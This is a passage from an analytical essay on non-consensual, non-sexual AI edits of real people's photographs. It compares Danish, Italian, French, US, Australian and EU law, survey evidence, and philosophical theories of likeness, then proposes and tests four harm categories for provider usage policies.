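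The bill's main purpose is to get platforms to act. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must deal with reports of illegal content, and each country's law helps determine what is illegal. According to EPRS, a person who reports content must give a precise, well-supported explanation of why it is illegal. Today the woman in the gown would have to persuade a moderator that a modest dress amounts to harassment or improper manipulation. Under section 73a, she would have to show that the picture is a realistic fake of her and state that she never agreed to it. The person who posted it would then have to prove that she had agreed.

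As in Google's complaint procedure for Gemini, nobody has to guess whether the person pictured consented, but the rule helps her only once she has found the picture. A politician could also abuse the rule by reporting a genuine but embarrassing photograph as a fake, and a platform that removed the photograph without checking would suppress accurate information.

### Is an edited photograph an "imitation"?

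The man who put the woman in a gown could argue that he has not imitated her, because her face, hair and posture come from her own photograph and his software generated only the gown, which is not a physical characteristic. On this reading, section 73a would cover the Natasha videos, in which software generated Loiek's speech and movements, but not an edit of a genuine picture.

The ministry's explanation suggests the opposite. The ministry describes manipulating existing pictures, video and sound as part of the problem, and accepts that basic editing tools can be used to generate an imitation. Stampe's own example was a photograph from her profile that somebody had turned into a video in which she seemed to speak.

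The narrow reading would also make the outcome depend on the software, since inpainting leaves the original face unchanged and an instruction-driven editor regenerates it. Only the regenerated face would count as an imitation, even if nobody could tell the two pictures apart. A court would have little reason to accept that distinction.

An edited photograph is therefore probably an imitation if it realistically changes how the person appears. The case is clearest for the edit that darkened Nekima Levy Armstrong's skin, since skin is a physical characteristic on any definition. It is weaker for edits to clothing, because a Danish judge might decide that section 73a protects a person's body and voice but not their clothes.

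The broad reading could make ordinary retouching unlawful. In the Sommer case, the German judges exempted changes too trivial to matter, but the Danish draft has no such threshold. A bride would need every guest's consent to post a wedding photograph in which software had slimmed them all. A judge could avoid that result by treating a lightly retouched photograph as a photograph and not an imitation, but would then have to decide how much retouching makes it an imitation.

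### The satire exception and its limit

Section 73a does not apply to imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society. This exception does not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as their life, health, private life, reputation or property. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the same rule in the October bill.

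The ministry's examples of dangerous misinformation include a realistic fake of a police chief calling for vigilante justice and a fake of a well-known person urging people to make particular large financial transactions. It takes harm to reputation to mean serious damage, such as the loss of a job or a false link to a crime. The publisher need not have known that the imitation was misinformation.

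Much depends on whether the joke is obvious. Judges would consider the quality of the imitation, the setting and what the person appears to do or say. In a video, both the picture and the sound should make the joke clear, because people often watch with the sound off. Politicians and other public figures would have to tolerate more than private people.

The White House's crying picture would probably fail this test, because nothing in it showed that it was a joke. Its makers could not easily call it criticism of power either, since they held power over the woman in it, who was in custody. The ministry's definition includes ridicule only if it is clear, which rules out a DignifAI gown picture posted as an ordinary photograph, even if participants claimed to be criticising society.

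Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected that "misinformation" has no clear definition in Danish law and that the limit could therefore deter satire and criticism of the powerful. A member of parliament raised this concern with the minister in *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del Spørgsmål 29* and asked whether the government had documented any case in which a deepfake had threatened Danish democracy. The ministry's notes do define misinformation, as untrue, misleading or erroneous information that could lead to harm. Many satirical works would fit that definition, so the requirement of a specific and serious danger provides nearly all the protection for satire.

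Stampe conceded that the line would be hard to draw and said the courts would have to draw it. She also told the news agency Ritzau that she found the video made from her photograph a violation, even though it might have carried the word "satire" at the end or appeared on a satire page. Her bill might not have helped her, because it mainly protects people from fakes that others could believe, and part of her complaint was that somebody had used her face and body at all.

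A separate exception would let journalists reproduce an imitation when they need it to report the news. Danish newspapers could print the crying picture beside a photo of Levy Armstrong's real expression, but they could not use it just for decoration.

### Is copyright the right place for it?

Several legal scholars agree that people need protection but object to putting it in the Copyright Act. Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright professor, made this case in an August 2025 blog post about Denmark and the Netherlands subtitled "Right idea, wrong legal framework". A member of parliament took up the criticism that October in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del Spørgsmål 26* (2025). Copyright traditionally encourages people to share creative work by letting owners license it and collect payment, whereas section 73a is meant to prevent sharing.

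Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, call the proposal "fundamentally flawed" in concept and purpose, though they accept it is well meant. European law has traditionally treated voice and image as part of a person's personality, and Verfassungsblog warns that making them intellectual property could let people transfer them and companies trade in them.

The ministry responds to some of this in its draft. Section 73a is closely related to the new rule for performers, and the Copyright Act already governs many of the photographs and recordings used to make imitations. The ministry would rename the law the "Copyright etc. Act", because one of the new rights is a personal right. It would also keep section 73a out of collective licensing, in which an organisation grants permission on behalf of many rights holders, because a person's characteristics are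 closely tied to their personality. Denmark's existing unwritten rules on personal images would remain in force.

This answer does not fully resolve Verfassungsblog's worry, because the draft lets people agree to transfer the right to use an imitation. A young model could sign away more than she understands, as nearly happened in New York with Mary Jane Russell's broad release. The requirement of specific and informed consent should partly protect such a model. The choice of statute makes little difference to the rights of the woman on the beach, who does not want to license anything.

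It might even help her in practice. In the audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, X acted quickly on copyright reports but not on reports of nudity. Platforms have efficient procedures for copyright complaints, though nothing obliges them to use those procedures for a complaint about someone's face.

### Italy and France: when deception is a crime

Italy has gone further than the Danish bill by making it a crime to spread some non-sexual fakes. Article 612-quater of its Penal Code took effect on 10 October 2025 as part of a general law on AI. People face one to five years in prison if they cause someone unjust harm by spreading, without consent, pictures, videos or voices that AI has falsified or altered and that could be mistaken for genuine. The victim normally has to file a complaint before prosecutors can act. The offence covers only conduct since it took effect, so courts have had little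 time to interpret it.

It is unclear whether the gown picture causes "unjust harm" if the woman loses neither work nor friends. Italian civil courts already protect people against misrepresentation of their outlook, as they did for the cancer specialist Umberto Veronesi. If Italian criminal judges take the same view, falsely showing a secular woman as devout could itself count as the harm. If they instead require measurable damage, many edits will go unpunished.

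It may be hard to prove that someone used AI, as the Italian law requires. Nobody has publicly identified the tool used in Levy Armstrong's case. An Italian prosecutor with a similar picture might prove that it was false, harmful and published without consent, and still fail because somebody could have made it in Photoshop. The Danish draft avoids this problem by covering any digital tool.

French law has punished undisclosed montages since 1970. Article 226-8 of the Penal Code makes it an offence to show the public or a third party a montage of someone's words or image without their consent, unless the montage is obvious or the person showing it says what it is. A 2024 law extended the article to pictures and sounds generated by algorithms. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a fine of €15,000, or two years and €45,000 if the offender used an online service.

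The French article requires neither harm nor insult, and it needs no separate exception for satire because obvious jokes fall outside it. It is closer to the reasoning in the Sommer case than the Danish or Italian text is. It also covers a fake sent to a single friend, which section 73a would allow.

The table applies the four rules to an AI-made gown picture whose subject did not consent.

| Rule | Posted as if real | Posted beside the original | Sent to one friend as if real |
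|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, section 73a (bill) | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| Denmark, section 264e | A crime if improper | A crime if improper | A crime if improper, but private use may be proper |
| Italy, article 612-quater | A crime if it causes unjust harm | Probably lawful | A crime if it causes unjust harm |
| France, article 226-8 | A crime | Lawful | A crime |

DignifAI's edits mostly appeared with the original in view. Three of the four rules would not have covered them, because those rules punish or prohibit deception. The older Danish offence does not require deception. A judge could decide that using a woman's photograph to shame her is improper even if every viewer knows the dress is fake, but the word "improper" gives a moderator little help in reaching the same conclusion.

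The EU's AI Act also covers non-sexual fakes, by requiring labels. Under Article 50, due to apply from 2 August 2026, companies whose systems generate pictures must mark those pictures in a way that software can read, and people who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't have to disclose this, which would exempt most of those who make gown pictures. The White House's crying picture would have complied with the rule if it had been labelled.

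### Laws that start from intimate content

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of someone without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers AI fakes and requires platforms to remove reported pictures within 48 hours. But "intimate" means nudity or sexual conduct, so the Act would not help Levy Armstrong or the woman in the gown, and it does not cover many of Grok's bikini edits.

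In 2026, EU lawmakers considered adding AI tools that make non-consensual intimate pictures to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. A kind of tool is easier to ban when it has a recognisable bad purpose, as a nudifying app does. The DignifAI app also had a single purpose, making modesty edits, but a ban on nudification would not cover it.

Laws limited to sexual images can demand fast removal without threatening much legitimate speech, because a platform employee can usually recognise nudity in seconds and few people have a good reason to publish a stranger's nude picture. A 48-hour rule for every realistic and unwelcome edit would force platforms to judge jokes, news pictures and family quarrels just as quickly, and many would remove whatever anyone reported.

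Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 lets a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, order the removal of intimate images posted without consent, and people who post them face civil penalties. An image can be intimate without being sexual if it shows a person without attire of religious or cultural significance that she consistently wears in public because of her background. The Act also covers altered images.

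The rule depends on how the particular woman dresses, not on treating hair as private in general or headscarves as special objects. She can show how she dresses with her own photographs and the word of people who know her. A woman who wore a scarf once to visit a mosque would have no claim. The edit Amani Al-Khatahtbeh alleges, in which Grok removed her hijab, seems to be the kind the definition was made for.

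But the image must also show the person in circumstances in which an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy. A leaked photograph of a woman bareheaded at home fits that condition, but edits usually fit it badly because strangers tend to start from a picture taken in public. In the picture that Julien Odoul posted, the woman without her hijab is crossing a street, where nobody expects privacy. Read literally, the definition would not cover that picture, even though her hair was private before the edit. An Australian court could consider where the woman expects to be seen without her hijab instead of where the edit puts her, but the wording makes that a difficult argument.

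The definition also covers edits that remove religious dress but not edits that add it. A Sikh man could use it if someone shared a picture of him at home with his turban edited away, but a woman who has left her faith could not use it against a picture that puts the headscarf back on.

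## Are these edits harmful, or wrong without harm? A survey and the philosophers

Public opinion, at least in the United States, supports lawmakers who single out sexual fakes. *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) reports three studies of what American adults think of deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes that show a person saying or doing something they never said or did. (Some later papers wrongly describe the participants as British.) The main study asked a representative sample about videos, some pornographic and some not, made without the consent of the person shown. Kugler and Pace also compared videos labelled as fictional with unlabelled ones, and videos of inherently defamatory conduct, such as illegal drug use, with more innocent scenes.

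Participants regarded the pornographic videos as extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for the people who made them. Labelling these videos as fictional did not lead participants to judge them less wrong. But they judged the other videos substantially less wrong if a label disclosed that they were fake, or if the scene was not defamatory.

In one follow-up study, participants wanted people who make deepfakes to face both civil and criminal liability. In another, participants rated deepfake pornography and the sharing of real nude pictures without consent as equally harmful, but found the deepfake slightly more blameworthy. The gap was small, but it suggests that people don't judge a wrong only by the harm it does.

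Most of DignifAI's edits had both features that softened these judgments, since the campaign was open about the editing and a long dress is not defamatory. If people think about photographs as they do about videos, they would judge such an edit much less harshly than a fake nude. They would probably judge the White House's unlabeled picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong crying more harshly than DignifAI's edits, although tears are not defamatory either.

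People can judge something "substantially less wrong" and still disapprove of it a good deal. They may also object less to edited photographs than to edited videos, because many of them have retouched their own photographs. A label that says "this is fictional" tells viewers not to believe what they see, but DignifAI disclosed its edits by showing the woman beside a covered-up version of herself, and that comparison was the insult. Labels softened people's judgments in the survey, but we can't conclude from that whether this kind of disclosure would.

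The participants were also onlookers. Someone who sees a stranger's picture with a headscarf added can't know what a headscarf means to her. She might mind an edit that everyone else finds mild, or be less bothered than they are, like the woman who found DignifAI's picture of her funny.

Kugler and Pace argue from their results that courts should treat bans on pornographic deepfakes like bans on sharing real intimate pictures, which get more leeway under the First Amendment than defamation claims do. They think the law can probably reach other deepfakes only through defamation. On that view, the woman in the gown has no claim, because being shown in a gown doesn't hurt her reputation.

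Goodyear, in *Dignity and Deepfakes*, sees another route in the right of publicity, which he would use to protect dignity and to make platforms remove improper deepfakes. He points out that this right emerged over a century ago, when a new technology first let people capture a likeness and spread it widely. False light is a further route in the states that recognise it. In any case, Kugler and Pace were asking what American law may punish, so their conclusion doesn't limit what a usage policy can forbid.

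They also thought heavier penalties might be justified for a defamatory deepfake than for the same claim in writing, because people seem to see more harm in the deepfake. This bears on the dispute over whether DignifAI's pictures added anything to the rude comments that women get anyway, though the comparison involved defamation.

### Newer surveys

Americans are much stricter when pollsters ask about likeness in general. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports an online Ipsos poll from 22 to 25 August 2025, in which 84% agreed that people need protection from AI-made "digital replicas" that use their voice or appearance without permission. More than half agreed strongly, and only 7% disagreed. Democrats (90%) and Republicans (84%) hardly differed, given a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

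The statement mentions only the lack of permission, not sex, deception or harm, so agreeing with it comes close to endorsing the authority interest. But it is also easy to agree with, because the pollsters named no satire, news report or family joke that such protection might prevent. A man could agree strongly and still put his sister in a Victorian gown for her birthday card. "Digital replica" also suggests a synthetic double, like the "Natasha" that strangers made from Olga Loiek's face, more than a holiday photograph with the dress changed.

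Slightly fewer respondents, 75%, supported a right to license one's voice and likeness for AI training. Susanna Lee, who worked on the survey, concluded that people are more comfortable with "protections from harm" than with "ownership rights". The breakdown only partly supports her conclusion. Opposition was no higher (6%), and the difference came from people with no opinion, whose share rose from 9% to 19%. The two statements also covered different subjects, training a model on someone's voice and publishing a fake of them.

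People can support consent in general and still tolerate particular edits made without it. *One in four unconcerned about non-consensual sexual deepfakes* (2025), from the British campaign group CARE, describes a survey of 1,700 people for the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. A quarter either accepted sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent or were neutral about them. The share who would not object to a non-sexual edit, such as one that puts the person in a gown, is probably a good deal larger.

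Women who can imagine themselves as targets are less forgiving. In interviews for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), participants overwhelmingly rejected the idea that deepfakes are playful. One called them "almost like a weapon". Another had used an app with a former boyfriend to make videos of the two of them kissing and hugging. After she married someone else, he sent the videos to her husband, and she was terrified that it would end in divorce. She had agreed to make the videos, and a nudity filter would probably not have blocked them. The harm came from their being sent to her husband. Her case also shows how easily private images can be shared.

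Disclosure may protect the person shown less than onlookers assume. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a week-long experiment in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants saw either a genuine political address or a manipulated one. The American fake made Representative Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. The fakes damaged the politicians' standing even among viewers who realised they were fake. So a person can judge a known fake to be a minor wrong and still think a little less of its subject. The finding doesn't transfer neatly to an edit that puts someone in a modest gown, which isn't disgraceful in the way that sympathy for rioters would be to Pelosi's voters. Working out that a video is fake also differs from reading a label first.

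None of these researchers tested an identity-altering edit of an ordinary person's photograph, and nobody else seems to have done so by late 2026. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia sexualised deepfakes, varying the victim's race and gender to see how that affected judgments of blame and harm. A researcher could use the same method with edits that add gowns and headscarves, to find out whether people mind the edits of women more than the one that put Elon Musk in a suit. Studying how the people shown feel would take volunteers willing to see edits of themselves, and those most likely to be hurt would be the least likely to volunteer.

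### Portrayed against one's will

Surveys record what people think is wrong, but people can be mistaken. Philosophers have tried to explain what makes some deepfakes wrong. De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not wrong in themselves. Whether one is wrong depends on whether the person shown would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. She puts the most weight on the person's objection. In her view, a wrongful deepfake is distinctive because it uses data about someone's face or voice to show them in a way they would be unwilling to be shown.

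De Ruiter starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat another person merely as a means. Someone who makes a fake of you for his own ends, against your will, breaks that principle. But so does anyone who ignores your wishes about anything important, and she thinks the principle can't explain why the misuse of a face is so disturbing. To explain that, she turns to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people are their bodies rather than having them. Other people know us by our faces and voices, so, she argues, manipulating a realistic image of someone's face interferes with the way that person's identity takes shape among others. She cites women whose faces strangers had put into pornography, one of whom desperately wanted to say, "That's not me!"

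De Ruiter derives from this a right to digital self-representation. The right only forbids manipulating data about a person's face or voice to make highly realistic footage that shows them in ways they would object to. It does not give people general control over how others portray them, so a hostile biography, an unkind cartoon or an accurate photograph that the subject hates doesn't breach it.

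The gown picture would breach it, if still photographs count, because the woman would never wear such a thing. That would be so even if the man labelled the picture or, as in the Sommer case, the change was flattering. The birthday card would be fine, because De Ruiter accepts fakes made without the subject's "known, foreseeable, or probable disapproval", a looser condition than consent. One of her examples is a husband who put his wife into a famous late-night television show.

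This is close to how decent people already behave with pictures of their friends, but it is hard to apply to strangers. A provider can't ask the woman on the beach whether she would mind. Most people would guess correctly that she would object to a nude, but they would often guess wrong about a longer skirt or a hat.

The test also gives weight to objections that deserve little. A man might object to a picture in which he appears to be gay, or Black, only because he despises gay or Black people. De Ruiter's right protects his will, whatever his reasons. One can accept that he has this right without sharing his view, just as a homeowner may turn away a visitor for a bad reason. But a moderator who removed the picture would be acting on the man's prejudice.

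Satire is a bigger problem, because a politician would object to almost any funny picture of himself, and a realistic one would seem to breach the right even if everybody got the joke. De Ruiter leaves the exact scope of the right to later work, but as it stands, the right would protect Elon Musk from the suit.

She also wrote about video and audio. One of her witnesses, Kate, whose face someone had put into a sex video, said that a Photoshop picture is static and "can be very obvious", whereas a moving face made her panic. Image editors are much better now, so an edited photograph need not look fake. But it still shows a single moment, and a viewer may find it easier to dismiss than a minute of speech.

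### Whether false information can violate privacy

Several providers treat unauthorised likenesses as a privacy matter. Google's help page lists using someone's image without consent among its examples of privacy violations, and SpaceXSI bans false portrayals in a clause about privacy and publicity. This classification is odd for a picture of something that never happened, because privacy normally concerns true facts that a person would like to keep to herself, and the gown picture reveals none.

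In *Can Deepfakes Violate an Individual's Moral Right to Privacy?*, Lundgren (2025) treats this puzzle as part of a broader, still disputed question, whether spreading or using false information about someone can violate a moral right to privacy at all. Philosophers usually start by defining privacy, so their answers depend on the definition. Lundgren instead reasons from premises that any conception of the right has to respect.

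A woman whose hijab a stranger has edited out of a photo may feel exposed even though the hair is invented, and she can't correct viewers without talking about her hair in public. A false picture can intrude on a private matter in this way without revealing it. Adding a hijab or a gown rarely does that. The complaint then is that viewers have been misled, or that a man has used her picture without permission, and neither sounds much like a loss of privacy.

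A provider gains little by calling every unwelcome edit a privacy violation. The word "privacy" suggests to moderators that they should look for something exposed, but a modesty edit exposes less than the original image.

### A trespass that does no damage

The remaining complaint is that the man used someone's likeness without permission. Kirkpatrick (2026) builds a theory on this complaint in *Deepfakes at face value*. He accepts that most wrongful deepfakes are harmful, but argues that harm can't be the whole explanation, because some would be wrong even if they harmed no one. Philosophers call such acts bare wrongs. Someone who walks across your land without permission wrongs you even if he damages nothing and you never find out. So does a friend who promises not to photograph you and then secretly does.

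Kirkpatrick explains these cases with an idea from the philosopher David Owens. People want to avoid harm, but they also want, for its own sake, to decide what others may do to them. A landowner's say over who enters is valuable to her even when no visitor would do damage. Kirkpatrick calls this an authority interest and argues that each of us has one in our own image and likeness. An unauthorised deepfake breaches that interest, and any harm that follows is a further wrong. A person can remove the wrong altogether by giving permission.

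He illustrates the point with a forged cheque. A owes B £50 and means to pay. Before he can, B steals A's chequebook, forges his signature and pays himself exactly £50. The cheque states the debt correctly and B gets only what he is owed, but B has wronged A, because only A had the right to authorise the payment. Likewise, Kirkpatrick says, a deepfake can wrong its subject even if everything it shows is true. Labelling the deepfake doesn't make it permissible, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't make the forgery permissible.

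Kirkpatrick's account fits DignifAI better than any theory based on deception, because under it neither openness about the edit nor a good motive is a defence. In the same way, entering someone's garden without permission is trespassing even if you only weed the flower beds.

The comparison with land is weaker in other respects. We know roughly where a garden ends, and law and custom settle the details, such as whether a child may fetch a ball. Nothing comparable settles how far a person's authority over her picture extends. Kirkpatrick plausibly says that publishing a photograph does not give others permission for every use of it, but it obviously permits some, such as looking at it, describing it and laughing at it. The analogy can't tell us whether people may also add a party hat to it, which is what we are trying to find out.

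Some trespasses are also more serious than others. Walking across an unfenced field is technically a wrong, but hardly anyone would call the police about it. If the gown is that sort of trespass, the woman has a complaint, but a provider could reasonably decide that it is too minor to act on. Kirkpatrick treats the harms that follow a deepfake as additional wrongs, but gives no way to compare the seriousness of harmless breaches.

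His more specific argument is that we show others who we are through what we do and say, so each of us has an interest in being the only source of the actions that others attribute to us. This argument applies to some of the identity-altering edits in earlier sections better than others. The Natasha videos violate that interest most clearly, because they made Loiek seem to speak and hold opinions. The gown violates it to some degree, since people choose their clothes and the picture implies a choice its subject didn't make. Levy Armstrong's tears are a less clear case, because nobody decides to cry, although staying calm had been her own doing. Darkening her skin attributed no action to her, so the objection to it has to rest on the general claim that she should decide who does what with her image, or on the fact that the picture was false and demeaning.

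*Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights* (Sturino, 2023) reaches a similar result more simply. Sturino compares arguments from privacy, defamation and property, and prefers the property argument, which holds that a person's likeness belongs to her. Kirkpatrick considers this compatible with his own account because he thinks ownership matters partly for the authority it gives the owner. But owners can sell what they own, a worry legal scholars have raised about Denmark's bill, whereas an authority interest need not be something a person can sell.

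### Painting and generating

Kirkpatrick thinks many ordinary uses of a person's image without permission do not wrong the person pictured. His examples are someone who shows a hairdresser a stranger's photograph to explain the cut they want, a hobbyist who paints a celebrity in oils from a public photograph, and an animator who draws a crude caricature of a politician.

Kirkpatrick argues that a portrait depicts a person, whereas a deepfake simulates her. A painter interprets a face with her own skill, so the portrait is her statement about the sitter. Deepfake software uses data about the face as raw material to produce a new performance by that person. Kirkpatrick calls this algorithmic conscription, and he thinks we have a right against it.

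The distinction works well for a talking video but badly for the gown. Suppose one man asks an image model to add the gown to a woman's photograph, and another spends an evening painting the same gown on by hand in Photoshop. The results look alike, and the woman would feel the same about both. If skill and labour turn a picture into a depiction, only the man who used the model has conscripted her. Nobody could tell how many of DignifAI's participants had used AI, so on this reading nobody could tell how many had wronged the women in that way. Kirkpatrick does extend his view to image violations that involve no AI, such as sharing real intimate pictures, so he might well count the Photoshop version as a wrong too, but he would then need another reason to excuse the realistic oil painting.

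The distinction also applies to harmless uses of AI. When a user asks an instruction-driven editor to remove a rubbish bin from behind a group of friends, the software may regenerate every face without the friends' consent. Few people would see this as wrong, presumably because the friends look the same as before. In that case, it matters whether the edit changed who they seem to be, not how the picture was made.

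Kirkpatrick's account also counts against some satire. Its example of permissible satire is a crude drawing, but the picture of Musk in a computer-generated suit is realistic and made from data about his face, so it seems to count as simulation. Kirkpatrick doesn't discuss whether the public's interest in mocking the powerful could outweigh the breach.

### The picture nobody will ever see

Kirkpatrick's most important case comes from the philosopher Carl Öhman. In it, person A posts photographs of herself online, and person B uses them to make a pornographic deepfake of her. A can never find out, and nobody else will ever see the picture or learn that it exists. Öhman thought most people would intuitively feel that B does something wrong, and Kirkpatrick agrees. Since A cannot lose sleep, work or friends over the picture, he concludes that making it must itself be wrong.

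De Ruiter's theory does not easily explain Öhman's case. She held that a pornographic deepfake would wrong its subject even if De Ruiter were the only person who ever saw it. But she explained the wrong by how a person's identity takes shape among other people, and in Öhman's case no one else is involved. Öhman explained the wrong partly by the role of pornography in the oppression of women. Kirkpatrick replies that a rich, white, heterosexual man would be wronged too.

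He admits that some people don't share the intuition and see a private deepfake as a fantasy made with more advanced tools. He calls this disagreement a "genuine intuition stalemate", so he aims only to explain the wrong to people who already feel there is one.

Now suppose that B instead makes a picture of A in a gown, under the same conditions. Much of what Kirkpatrick says to strengthen the intuition no longer applies, because he describes B as imposing a sexual script on A and using her for his gratification. B's attitude that her likeness is his to rearrange may remain. That attitude is still unpleasant in a man who covers up women because he thinks they ought to be ashamed, but a man who is sewing his wife a dress and wants to see how it would look on her doesn't have it. If only the first man seems to do wrong, our intuition is a response to contempt rather than to a breach of authority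 alone.

An emotion edit shows the same difficulty more clearly. A son who hasn't spoken to his father for years has one photograph of the two of them, in which his father scowls. He asks an image model to make his father smile, and keeps the result in a drawer. The picture is false, and his father, a proud man, gave no permission and would object if he knew. By Kirkpatrick's standard, and arguably by de Ruiter's, the son has wronged him. Many people would feel only sympathy for the son, and even those who see a wrong would hardly want a company to have refused him.

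Kugler and Pace's participants agreed with Kirkpatrick that a label does not excuse pornographic deepfakes. They disagreed with him about other deepfakes, or at least gave labels much more credit than the forged cheque analogy would suggest. Kirkpatrick could answer that participants found the labelled videos less wrong because a label removes the deception but leaves the misuse of the likeness. That would be a fair reply if participants still found the labelled videos clearly wrong because the person had not consented. Testing this would require asking people about a non-sexual picture that deceives nobody and that nobody else will see. Pollsters have so far asked only about fakes in general or fakes with an audience.

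## Harm categories based on the depicted person, tested on the cases

Strangers used Olga Loiek's face without changing it, a magazine changed Ron Sommer's without telling its readers, and DignifAI's participants openly changed pictures of women. A usage policy that treats all of this as one offence will either miss some of it or forbid harmless edits, such as those on birthday cards. The four categories proposed here separate these complaints. Each borrows from existing law, but no court, legislature or provider uses them as a set.

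### Four categories

False attribution (A) is an edit that gives an identifiable person a trait, feeling or belief that is not theirs, in a form that viewers could take for real. Traits include ethnicity, faith and way of life, but not the shape of a nose. The category draws on the Italian right to personal identity and the tort of false light, but drops the tort's requirement of serious offence. The clearest example is the edit that added tears to Nekima Levy Armstrong's face.

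Borrowed likeness (B) means using someone's face without permission to deliver another person's message or for another person's gain. It doesn't require a falsehood. The category comes from appropriation of likeness and the right of publicity, which also protect people who aren't famous. Post and Rothman (2020), in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity*, describe a suit by Facebook users whose identities were used to advertise products to their own friends. In another suit, plaintiffs accused Groupon of taking people's Instagram photographs to suggest that those people endorsed its deals. In both, the person seemed to speak for the product. If the category didn't require the person to seem to speak for someone else's product or message, it would cover every hostile cartoon, since a cartoonist also uses a face to make a point.

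Hidden distortion (C) is an undisclosed change to how an identifiable person looks, flattering or not, that anyone would notice when comparing the image with the original. Both the category and its minimum size for a change come from the German ruling on Sommer's face, in which the judges accepted that some changes might be too trivial to matter.

Imposed identity (D) is an edit that someone aims at a particular person to override her own choice about how she looks or lives, even if the maker labels it. Its closest source is Post and Rothman's right of dignity, which concerns the respect from others on which a person's sense of herself depends. They distinguish it from a right of control, which would let people decide how others may use their identities. Under Kirkpatrick's authority interest, which is close to the right of control, the gown picture that a man keeps on his phone would be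 a wrong. Imposed identity is narrower because the maker has to direct the edit at the woman, for instance by posting it under her photograph, tagging her or writing that she ought to dress like this.

Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, asks only whether the person shown authorised the fake and whether it deceives the public. Benabou (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private Rights in the Perspective of EU Law*, likewise treats deceiving the public and controlling the market for synthetic likenesses as separate concerns. Two questions are easier to apply than four categories, but they give the same answers for a DignifAI edit and for the card that shows someone's sister in a Victorian gown, since neither maker asked permission or deceived anybody. Rothman accepts that the law should not bar every unauthorised fake, so another criterion is needed to distinguish these two cases.

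Bariach and colleagues sort likeness harms by type of injury into seven groups, from sexual and reputational harm to blackmail and misinformation. A labelled gown edit fits none of them well. The closest is "illocutionary" harm, which means forcing someone to say something they would rather not have to say, such as a public denial. Loiek suffered this when she had to make a video explaining that she was not Natasha, but the woman in the gown has nothing to deny if everyone can see the original.

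### Eleven cases

The table applies X's January 2026 rule on revealing clothing and the four categories to five incidents and six ordinary requests. The answers assume that we know who made each edit, how they published it and what the person shown thought of it. The ordinary requests include a haircut preview made from the customer's own photograph, an obviously drawn cartoon of a minister, a card for a sister, who likes it, and a newspaper's request for a realistic picture of a finance minister staring into an empty safe.

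| Case | Revealing-clothing rule | A. False attribution | B. Borrowed likeness | C. Hidden distortion | D. Imposed identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DignifAI edit beside the original | No | No | Only if any message counts | No | Yes |
| Grok adds or removes a hijab, in a reply to the original | No | No | No | No | Yes, if a stranger asked for it |
| Levy Armstrong in tears | No | Yes | Only if any message counts | Yes | Yes |
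| Loiek as "Natasha" | No | Only for viewers who knew her | Yes | No | No |
| Sommer's altered face | No | No | No | Yes, if more than trivial | No |
| Haircut preview | No | No | No | No | No |
| Restored family photograph | No | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Passer-by removed | No | No | No | Possibly, for the people left in | No |
| Cartoon of a minister | No | No | Only if any message counts | No | No |
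| Birthday-card costume | Only if the costume is revealing | No | No | No | No |
| News illustration | No | Yes, unless labelled | No | Yes, unless labelled | No |

X's revealing-clothing rule covers none of the five incidents, but X wrote it to stop something else. The rule has little effect on ordinary users, though it would affect a brother who wants to edit a picture of his sister to dress her as a mermaid.

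Covering every incident takes three categories: borrowed likeness for Loiek, hidden distortion for Sommer, and imposed identity for the DignifAI and hijab edits. False attribution seems to add nothing for these incidents, because the only one it clearly covers also counts as a hidden distortion. But it would also cover edits that change only the person's surroundings, which hidden distortion would miss. Putting a secular politician in a prayer hall, or a foreign passport in a student's hand, can falsely suggest a faith or a nationality without altering the person's face or body.

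The categories also differ in how many harmless pictures they cover. Users almost never give someone a false religion by accident, but software often changes how people look without being asked to. A program that restores a torn family photograph has to invent the missing half of a grandmother's face, and one that colours it has to guess her skin tone. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) warns that a request for a "professional" appearance could have different effects depending on a person's gender or ethnicity. A user who asks for a better suit and gets lighter skin has not wronged anyone by asking. Providers should enforce a rule on hidden distortion by showing users what has changed, and refuse only in deliberate cases.

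A passer-by who is removed from a photograph has no complaint under any category, because he is no longer in the picture. Grok performed the same operation when users asked it to "remove the terrorist" from photographs and it erased people who looked Muslim. But if a user posts that result under the original, the edit singles out the person removed and imposes an identity on him.

Flagging the news illustration is correct, because a realistic picture of a minister at an empty safe would give readers a false belief about something he did. A caption saying the picture is a composite would fix that without limiting any legitimate use by the newspaper.

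A broader rule would be simpler. Feldman (2026), in *Grok's digital fakes of real people are criminal assault*, argues that it should be illegal to use anyone's photograph to make a fake image intended to depict that person. That rule would cover every incident in the table, but read literally, it would also cover the birthday card and the news illustration, labelled or not, and perhaps the grandmother's restored face.

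Two published test methods show why providers might not notice what they are missing. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that both read and generate images, has an AI judge look at the original and edited pictures but base its verdict only on what the edited one depicts, so an edit that puts someone in a gown passes. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) comes closer, because its reviewers label the likely purpose of an edit, and one option is "identity manipulation", defined as changing who a person appears to be. However, its guidelines add that ordinary changes of appearance do not necessarily count.

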